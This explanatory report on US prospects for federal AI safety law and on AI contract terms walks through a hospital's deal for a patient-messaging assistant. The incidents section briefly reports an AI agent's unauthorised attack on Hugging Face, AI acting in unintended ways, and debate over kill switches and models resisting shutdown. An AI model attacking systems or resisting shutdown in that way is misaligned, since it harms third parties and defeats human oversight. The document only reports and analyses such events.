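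The largest developers have moved towards outside scrutiny. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out a plan for managing the risks, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that independent evaluators with "employee-like access" were "a great idea" and promised to allow them. A company that already pays for evaluators has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay too. Amodei also opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state laws in 2025 and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. These positions don't commit a developer to supporting a particular bill, and the draft that Anthropic circulated in October was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

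State officials in both parties opposed that ban. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against it in May 2025, and a group of Republican governors objected the following month. Democrats also have less reason to concede preemption now that they control both chambers. Trahan changed the FRONTIER Act from a uniform national standard to a minimum one about two weeks after the election.

The most promising compromise is probably for Congress to preempt only state rules on incident reports and safety frameworks for frontier developers, and only once the federal versions are in force. State laws on consumer protection, children, liability and government purchasing would remain. A developer would then file one report after a serious incident, and residents of California and New York would always be covered by a rule. California's SB 53 already lets the state accept an equivalent federal reporting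 standard, so the idea should not be new to state legislators. But states would lose the power to set stricter reporting rules later, which many safety groups would oppose.

### Incidents, public opinion and money

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face changed the argument in Congress by giving legislators a real case to cite. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran worked on their AI Kill Switch Act shortly afterwards. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their bill. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five developers to report cases in which their AI had acted in unintended ways. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026), an article on the party's plans for 2027, also discusses the unauthorised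 cyberattacks.

These incidents support some kinds of law better than others. A duty to contain models during testing might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and with a reporting duty, officials would have learned of it sooner. A licence for public release would not have prevented it. Bill Gates rejected the case for kill switches, saying models can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and argued for compulsory monitoring instead.

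The alarm about AI is also greater than the evidence supports. Outages that affected air travel, email and banks in November increased fears about AI, but Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said an investigation had found no cyberattack. Concern doesn't necessarily produce votes for regulation, either. In September, at the height of the alarm, the Senate blocked Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down.

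A worse incident could still move Congress quickly if a bill were ready. The House passed an accounting reform bill in April 2002, after Enron's collapse, and a stronger Senate bill was waiting when WorldCom disclosed a huge fraud on June 25. President George W. Bush had favoured a weaker approach, but he signed the resulting Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30. An AI attack that shut a hospital or emptied bank accounts could have a similar effect if investigators could show that a model was responsible.

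Polls show broad support for regulation but are weaker evidence of support for any particular bill. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said its own polling found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. Few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety, so these figures probably overstate support for a law with real drawbacks.

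In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This is better evidence because the question included a tradeoff, though it covered data security as well as safety and didn't mention preemption, licensing or blocking a model.

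It is also unclear how many people voted on the issue. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance, says people called 2026 the "AI election" for a reason. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks AI was rarely the headline issue. Both could be partly right. Data centres became a local issue in many places, but voters angry about electricity prices don't necessarily want the government to require tests of frontier models.

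The industry's campaign spending makes a strict law less likely. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The committee favours a national framework over separate state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards.

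Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties, so the Democratic victory doesn't show that the industry's money was wasted. A few million dollars has little effect in a national wave election but could unseat a House member in a low-turnout primary. The money will probably have the most effect on details of a bill that few voters follow, such as its liability rule.

### What the Take It Down Act shows

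Congress has enacted few duties for AI companies. The Take It Down Act of 2025 is the clearest recent example of an AI-related law that passed. It makes publishing intimate images without the subject's consent a crime, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to prepare to remove such images within 48 hours of a request, a duty the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

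Cruz and Klobuchar, who later took part in the talks on frontier models, sponsored the bill. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her, was one of its most prominent supporters. The Senate passed it without opposition in December 2024, but the House didn't act before that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it in February, the House approved it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on May 19. Melania Trump had campaigned for it, and several large technology companies supported it.

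Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful material to meet the 48-hour deadline. The bill passed anyway because the victims were easy to identify, the duty was easy to explain, and the First Lady's support made a veto very unlikely. The law also left most state law in place, so its sponsors avoided a fight over preemption.

A frontier reporting law could copy some features of the Take It Down Act. "Tell the government within 72 hours if your model breaks into another company's computers" is about as simple as "remove this picture within 48 hours", and Hugging Face is an identifiable victim. A power to block models is less simple. The Take It Down Act restricts specific content after someone complains, and it doesn't require companies to get an official's permission before releasing a product. Its near-unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence about the prospects for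 licensing.

### The defence bill as a vehicle

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, suggests that Democrats could add AI rules to one of the routine bills that Congress must pass each year, rather than pass a separate safeguards law. The defence authorisation act is the obvious choice, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades and a president who vetoed it would have to explain why he was holding up military policy over an unrelated section.

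Trump vetoed the annual defense authorization act in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress completed the only successful override of his first term on January 1, 2021, with votes of 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The act directed NIST to write its AI Risk Management Framework, so Congress has already enacted AI policy over Trump's veto, although hardly any members were voting on the AI provisions.

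The armed services committees write the annual defence bill, and their leaders usually drop a section if the committee responsible for its subject objects strongly. An attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the 2025 act failed, while section 1513, on the security of AI that the Pentagon buys, stayed in. Rules for defence suppliers or for reporting foreign theft of model weights would therefore be easier to pass this way than a licensing system for every frontier developer.

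In November 2026 the AI dispute around the current defence bill was about chip exports. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that a statement by Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, touched on the chip export provisions. The next two defence bills would normally pass in December 2027 and December 2028. The second may be the better opportunity for a safeguards law, because the elections will be over and members will know who the next president is.

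### Forecasts and what would change them

Published forecasts differ. Mills said on November 6 that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". He gave no figure, and the legislation under discussion included bills on data-centre electricity costs. Casey Burgat, who directs a legislative affairs programme at George Washington University, told Stevenson that he saw little room for bipartisan lawmaking and expected investigations to come first. Smith thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

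Share prices are only a rough guide to whether Congress will pass a safeguards law. Technology companies lost about $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election, partly because investors worried that Congress would slow AI development. Claims Journal reported that they also worried that spending on data centres wouldn't pay off, so the odds of a law can't be estimated from the fall.

The estimates below cover statutes enacted between January 3, 2027, and January 3, 2029, whether Trump signs them or Congress overrides his veto. A voluntary programme, an executive order or a rule that applies only to government suppliers wouldn't count.

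| What the statute does | Chance |
|---|---|
| Requires at least the largest frontier developers to report serious incidents or undergo outside testing | About 50% |
| Lets federal officials stop a release or suspend a model on safety grounds, including in emergencies | About 25% |
| Requires federal approval before every release of a frontier model | About 5% |

The narrow law has the better chance because developers, safety groups and members of both parties already accept much of it. The main risk is that they agree on reporting and testing but not on preemption, which Congress has failed to settle before. Congress could also lose time to the investigations and the 2028 presidential campaign. The chance of passage by the end of 2027 is much lower, around 20%.

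The chance that Congress will create a power to block models is low, but it would be even lower without support from Cruz and Thune as well as Democrats. The administration has already used export law to block models, and some developers might prefer a statute. But after the Anthropic dispute, many Democrats will hesitate to give this administration more power over AI companies. Republicans who distrust regulators may also hesitate, because a later Democratic president would inherit the power.

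A statement from Trump would change these estimates most. If he said he would sign a reporting law that left most state laws alone, the chance of such a law would rise to about 80%. A firm veto threat would cut it to perhaps 25%. Early signs may come by mid-February 2027, when the SI Force's plan is due. If the SI Force recommended legislation, Republicans would find it politically easier to vote for a bill.

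A bipartisan markup in either Commerce committee before August 2027 would suggest that a safeguards law is more likely to pass, especially if the bill included a settlement on state law. Without such a markup, the defence bill would be the main hope for passing a law. If a signatory of the accord fails to hire an auditor, voluntary promises will look weak and the case for a law will be stronger, but useful audits with published results would let opponents argue that a law is unnecessary.

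A serious attack by an AI agent would raise both estimates, and the chance of a blocking power would rise more if the model had passed its developer's own tests. Another forced withdrawal like Fable 5's could also help, by persuading developers that they would be safer under a law than under informal demands from the Commerce Secretary.

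## Private contract terms that can absorb new rules

The rules on AI can change within weeks, well before a three-year contract ends. California rewrote its licensing rule for image generators eight weeks after it took effect. A business that buys or resells AI can prepare by agreeing in the contract who must adapt to new rules, who pays and when either side may leave. Few businesses seem to have done this. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and rarely found terms specific to AI.

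What follows explains common terms and is not legal advice. All the figures in the example are illustrative.

### A three-year deal on 30 days' notice

Suppose a hospital signs a contract with a software vendor on January 1, 2027. The hospital pays $600,000 a year for an AI assistant that answers patients' messages about appointments and prescriptions and passes anything urgent to a nurse. The vendor's software sends each message to a frontier developer's model, and the vendor pays the developer $150,000 a year to use it. The hospital has no contract with the developer.

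The vendor has promised three years of service, but it buys the model on terms that the developer can change much sooner. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with OpenAI's terms. Most of the OpenAI entries come from the May 2025 version of its services agreement. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such changes, so a buyer should check each point.

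| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Price changes | 30 days after notice | 14 days after posting |
| Changes to terms or service | New terms apply after 30 days, or at once if they respond to a change in law | Customer may leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do |
| Suspension | Among other grounds, if the law prohibits the service or supplying it would become materially more expensive | If the law requires it, the customer breaks the terms or there is a security emergency |
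| Ending the agreement | Anthropic may leave for any reason on 30 days' notice | Either side may leave if the other doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days |
| Protection against third-party claims | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Usual limit on liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Same |

Anthropic's cost ground for suspension matters most here, because a new law could make the model unavailable to the vendor without prohibiting it.

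The vendor must also check that the hospital's use is allowed. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. These terms override the customer's main agreement if the two conflict, so a vendor that negotiates an exception should make sure the exception takes priority over them.

### Guardrails that a test can measure

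A promise of "responsible AI" gives a hospital little to enforce. Texas Bar Practice's *Law Firm AI Vendor Addendum* (2025), a sample for law firms, relies partly on "generally accepted principles of responsible AI use". The Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023), a British set of model terms, recommends measurable benchmarks instead.

The hospital's contract could define unsafe answers in a scoring guide, with examples such as telling a patient to change a dose or revealing another patient's details. It could then limit unsafe answers to 1% of ordinary messages. Deliberate attempts to trick the assistant need a separate limit because they produce unsafe answers more often. The contract should also limit wrongful refusals, or the vendor could meet the safety target with an assistant that answers almost nothing.

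Vendors usually object that no one can guarantee how a language model will behave. Stating the performance requirement as a percentage partly answers this because it allows for some failures, but the parties can still disagree about what a test result proves.

Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 messages and finds 12 unsafe answers, or 1.2%. That looks like a breach, but another 1,000 messages might have produced 8 or 15. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary between samples, is:

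√(0.012 × 0.988 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0034, or 0.34 percentage points

Adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 1.9%. The Wilson method, which works better for rare events, gives 0.7% to 2.1%. Both ranges include 1%, so the assistant may be within its limit. If its true rate were exactly 1%, about 30% of such tests would still produce 12 or more unsafe answers.

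The hospital hasn't proved a breach by the usual scientific standard, but a US court in a contract case generally requires only that a breach be more likely than not. If every possible rate had seemed equally likely before the test, this result would make it about 80% likely that the true rate is above 1%, so the hospital could win.

The parties can avoid that argument by agreeing on a decision rule. They might count 16 or more unsafe answers in 1,000 as a breach, since an assistant with a true rate of 1% would fail that test less than 5% of the time. This protects the vendor from bad luck, but an assistant with a true rate of 1.5% would pass more than half the time.

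A test of 10,000 messages is fairer to both sides. If it found 120 unsafe answers, also 1.2%, the 95% range would be just above 1.0% to 1.4%, and the hospital would have a much stronger case. But if a nurse needs two minutes to grade each answer, grading would take about 333 hours. The parties could start with 1,000 messages and test 10,000 new ones only if the first round finds more than ten unsafe answers.

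*AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from ThoughtRiver, which sells contract-review software, suggests a compromise that gives the customer a remedy if performance falls, for example, more than 10% below the benchmark over a "statistically significant sample size". For the hospital, that would mean a rate above 1.1%. Measuring the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 messages, so the parties should specify the sample size in the contract instead of relying on that phrase.

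An average can also hide the worst failures. An answer that tells a patient to ignore chest pain matters more than 20 that leave out a phone number. The contract can list critical failures and require the vendor to fix the assistant immediately after a single confirmed case of any of them.

### No weakening without consent

A good test result at signing is of little use if the vendor later loosens the filter to save money. The contract can bar the vendor from weakening the guardrails without the hospital's written consent, and define "weaken" as scoring worse on the agreed test.

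Suppliers resist limits on updates because they need to change their products quickly and can't ask every customer first. The Society for Computers & Law's supplier-friendly clauses let the supplier update the system at its discretion and without notice. The society's customer-friendly version forbids updates that reduce features or performance, and can require the supplier to keep earlier versions and restore one on request.

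The contract could require the vendor to get the hospital's consent before changing its own instructions, filters or rules for involving a nurse. The vendor could make urgent security fixes without prior consent and explain them within two days. Since the vendor can't promise that the developer will never change the underlying model, it can agree to test each change and switch the assistant off if the results fall below the limit.

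### Time to test the next model

The hospital will almost certainly have to replace its first model before the contract ends. According to its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic could retire every current model by November 9, 2027, less than a year into the contract. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. At that pace, the hospital would need two or three replacements during a three-year contract.

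Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised ones, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. But on October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, three months later. A user of the OpenAI Developer Community complained that this came "without required notice". A vendor that needs six months' notice should get it written into a signed agreement, because a company can change or depart from a policy on its website.

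A 60-day notice period is tight. If the vendor takes a week to tell the hospital and two weeks to adapt its software, 39 days remain, and a 30-day test leaves nine days to fix problems and switch over. The hospital's contract should therefore require the vendor to pass on retirement notices within a week and give the hospital at least 30 days with the new model while the old one is still running.

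The test must use the hospital's own cases. Zava recommends comparing failed tasks, speed and cost as well as acceptable answers. It also warns buyers to check when their testing tools will shut down, because OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on the day Sonnet 4.5 retired.

Vendors dislike promising a full 30 days when a developer controls the retirement date. They can reduce the risk by keeping a second developer's model ready. They should also check which company runs the service they use, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on some of their platforms. A vendor that has fine-tuned an OpenAI model, meaning trained it further on its own examples, loses the custom version when OpenAI shuts down the original. On January 6, 2027, OpenAI will also stop letting existing customers start new self-service fine-tuning, so the vendor may have to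 rebuild the assistant another way.

### Incident notices that arrive in time

A general duty to report problems "promptly" can lead to delay. The parties should list every reporting deadline that applies to any of them and work backward from the shortest. In the hospital's case, the shortest is the 24 hours New York will give large frontier developers to report an incident that puts lives in imminent danger. If the hospital sees that danger first, it might have four hours to alert the vendor, and the vendor another four to alert the developer.

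If the customer were a bank, it would have to tell its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident had occurred. It might not be able to determine that until the vendor explained why the system failed.

Suppliers argue that short reporting deadlines produce false alarms, especially over wrong answers. ThoughtRiver suggests 24 hours for security breaches, 48 to 72 hours for accuracy problems and five business days for regulatory matters. Those deadlines suit a furniture shop's chatbot, but 72 hours is too long when wrong advice could injure a patient. The hospital could ask for a short first notice within hours and a full explanation within ten business days. In return, it could agree not to treat the first notice as an admission of fault.

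### Audit access and confidentiality

The hospital can test the assistant's answers itself, but it needs audit access to learn whether the vendor keeps patient data or ignores warnings. Texas Bar Practice's addendum lets a law firm request documents or audit access on reasonable notice, but it sets no deadline for reporting incidents and has no term covering changes in models or law. The May 2025 OpenAI agreement offered a copy of an independent security audit once a year. That audit report could help the vendor check data security but wouldn't show whether the assistant gives safe medical answers.

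Suppliers worry that an audit will expose trade secrets or interrupt work. As a compromise, ThoughtRiver proposes an annual audit of data use and security by an outside auditor whom both sides accept and who must keep the findings confidential. The auditor may not examine model design or the sources of training data unless there is evidence of a breach. The hospital should add guardrail test records to the list of what the auditor may examine.

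The parties also need to agree on who pays for audits. Under ThoughtRiver's buyer-friendly wording, the vendor seems to pay whether or not the auditor finds a problem. It would be fairer for the hospital to pay for routine audits and the vendor to pay if an audit uncovers a serious failure.

The Society for Computers & Law offers a remedy for missing records. If a supplier fails to keep a promised log, a court would presume whatever the log was needed to prove, unless the supplier showed otherwise. The customer would still have to prove that the failure caused its loss.

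Confidentiality terms usually allow disclosures that the law requires. That exception may not cover a voluntary report to a body such as CAISI, the federal testing unit. The contract should therefore also allow the parties to share safety findings with a regulator or public safety body that asks for them.

### Passing duties to the developer

Without a flow-down term, the hospital's audit right might cover records that only the developer holds. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) would have each party get written promises from its suppliers to provide the information and technical access needed for compliance. But the drafters expect that a company integrating someone else's AI will not want to promise more than the original developer has.

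The dispute is usually about who bears the risk when the developer promises the vendor less than the vendor promises the hospital. If the developer refuses to give notice of incidents within four hours, the vendor can't honestly promise that the hospital will hear within eight. It can promise to monitor the developer's public alerts, pass on any notice at once and run its own tests every week. Before signing, the vendor should give the hospital a list of the duties the developer has refused, so the hospital can decide which risks to accept.

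### A new audit duty in month 14

A change-in-law clause covers what happens when a new rule affects the service. Bird & Bird's *The AI Contract Conundrum* identifies two crucial questions for such a clause: who makes the necessary changes and who bears the cost. The Society for Computers & Law's 2024 draft leaves a blank for the parties to fill in who pays.

Suppose a state law takes effect in February 2028, month 14 of the contract. It requires a yearly independent audit of every AI system that advises patients. Each audit costs $120,000, and two are due before the contract ends, so the total cost is $240,000.

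| Change-in-law clause | Vendor pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor makes all legally required changes at no extra cost | $240,000 | $0 |
| The vendor may charge the hospital the reasonable cost of those changes | $0 | $240,000 |
| The vendor pays the first $40,000 each year, and the parties split the rest equally | $160,000 | $80,000 |

The first version gives the hospital a predictable budget, but the audits would cost the vendor 13% of its revenue from the deal. A careful vendor would charge more from the start to cover laws that might never pass, and a small one might fail. ThoughtRiver's buyer-friendly clause follows this version and gives the supplier 30 days after a law takes effect to comply, which could leave the hospital in breach of the law for a month.

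The second version gives the vendor little reason to find a cheaper auditor. The vendor might also charge several hospitals the full cost of the same audit. If ten hospitals use the product and one audit satisfies the law for all of them, each hospital's contract should count only a tenth of the cost, or $12,000 a year.

Under the third version, the vendor would absorb that $12,000 entirely, and both sides have a reason to control larger costs. Its wording might be:

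> When a new law requires a change to the service, the vendor will propose the change and its cost within 30 days of the law's publication. Where possible, the vendor will make the change before the law takes effect. The vendor will pay the first $40,000 of these costs each year, and the parties will share the rest equally. The hospital may end the contract without penalty if its share exceeds 10% of the annual fee. Any charge for a change ends when the law that required the change stops applying.

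If each audit costs $120,000, the hospital's share is $40,000 a year, below the $60,000 that would let it end the contract. At $180,000 per audit, its share would be $70,000 and it could leave. The last sentence of the clause covers repeal and preemption, so if Congress preempted the state law before the second audit, neither party would have to pay for that audit.

If the contract only requires each party to obey the laws that apply to it, the result depends on whom the legislature regulates. A law that put the audit duty on hospitals would make this hospital pay for the whole audit, possibly without giving it a right to the records its auditor needs.

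The developer does not share the cost in any of these versions, and it may add to the cost by raising prices to pay for its own compliance. The hospital can accept such increases up to a limit, such as 5% a year, if the vendor shows it the developer's notice.

The clause must also define "change in law". The Society for Computers & Law's 2024 definition includes official guidance and codes of practice, so even voluntary advice could start the process. Such a broad definition is useful if guidance only obliges the parties to discuss a change. A duty to "comply with all future guidance" is much harder to accept, because guidance can be vague, contradictory or costly to follow in full. The contract could instead require the parties to adopt guidance only when a regulator makes it binding or when they agree in writing on the scope and price of following it.

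### Suspension and exit

The hospital needs the right to turn the assistant off immediately if it endangers patients, without first proving a breach in court. Vendors fear that a customer will use a minor error to avoid paying. One compromise lets the hospital suspend the assistant immediately but withhold fees only if a joint review within ten days confirms the problem.

The vendor also needs the right to suspend service, because it can't supply a model that the government has ordered off the market, as happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. The hospital should have a backup plan, even if it's only to send messages to nurses. If the vendor can't restore a safe service within 30 days, the hospital should be able to end the contract and recover any prepaid fees.

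When the contract ends, the vendor should return the hospital's messages, test cases and settings in a usable format, delete its copies, and keep the service running at the normal rate for up to 90 days where that is legal and safe. The vendor must also check its own purchase commitments, because it could owe money for a model that the hospital no longer uses. Under the May 2025 OpenAI agreement, for example, a customer that left before using its minimum purchase generally owed the balance immediately, unless it left because of OpenAI's breach.

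### Indemnity and liability caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims. The developers' standard indemnities cover intellectual property claims, so they wouldn't cover a claim by a patient injured by bad advice. Under OpenAI's terms, a customer who ignored or disabled relevant safety features can lose even the indemnity against copyright claims over a model's output. The hospital should ask the vendor for an indemnity against claims caused by guardrail failures, and the vendor will want to exclude harm caused by the hospital's misuse.

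A liability cap limits the total one party can recover from the other. Suppose the hospital pays an injured patient $2 million. If the vendor's contract has the usual cap of one year's fees, the hospital can recover at most $600,000 from the vendor. The vendor can recover at most $150,000 from the developer, and possibly nothing, because the developers' terms exclude many indirect losses. The hospital is left paying at least $1.4 million.

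The hospital could ask for a higher liability cap of $1.8 million, or three years' fees, for patient injuries and data breaches. The hospital's share of the loss would fall to $200,000, but the vendor could lose $1.65 million even after a full recovery from the developer. The higher cap is worth little if the vendor can't pay, so the hospital should ask for proof of insurance that covers AI failures.

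These caps don't limit the patient's rights, because the patient never agreed to them. The hospital also can't simply blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer.

### Templates and bargaining power

Published templates can save drafting time, but no standard form has emerged. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page offers a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. Both are voluntary and meant for public buyers. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* notes that the clauses leave out payment and liability, two of the hardest subjects in the hospital's deal. Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* says the accompanying commentary gives little help with fitting the clauses into a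 full contract.

Many buyers can't negotiate. A clinic that spends $500 a month will probably have to accept the standard terms, but it can still choose a vendor with longer notice periods, avoid paying for three years in advance and keep a short set of test questions. Clinics that buy through a larger group may get better terms. Even a strong buyer can ask for too much, and the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* guide warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

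A contract also cannot waive a statutory duty. The hospital can make the vendor pay for an audit, but if the law requires the hospital to have one, the regulator can still penalise the hospital when the vendor doesn't arrange it. The hospital might then sue the vendor for the cost, although the Society for Computers & Law cautions that regulatory fines can be difficult to recover. For duties that carry heavy penalties, the hospital should keep its own calendar of deadlines and ask the vendor for evidence of compliance before each one.
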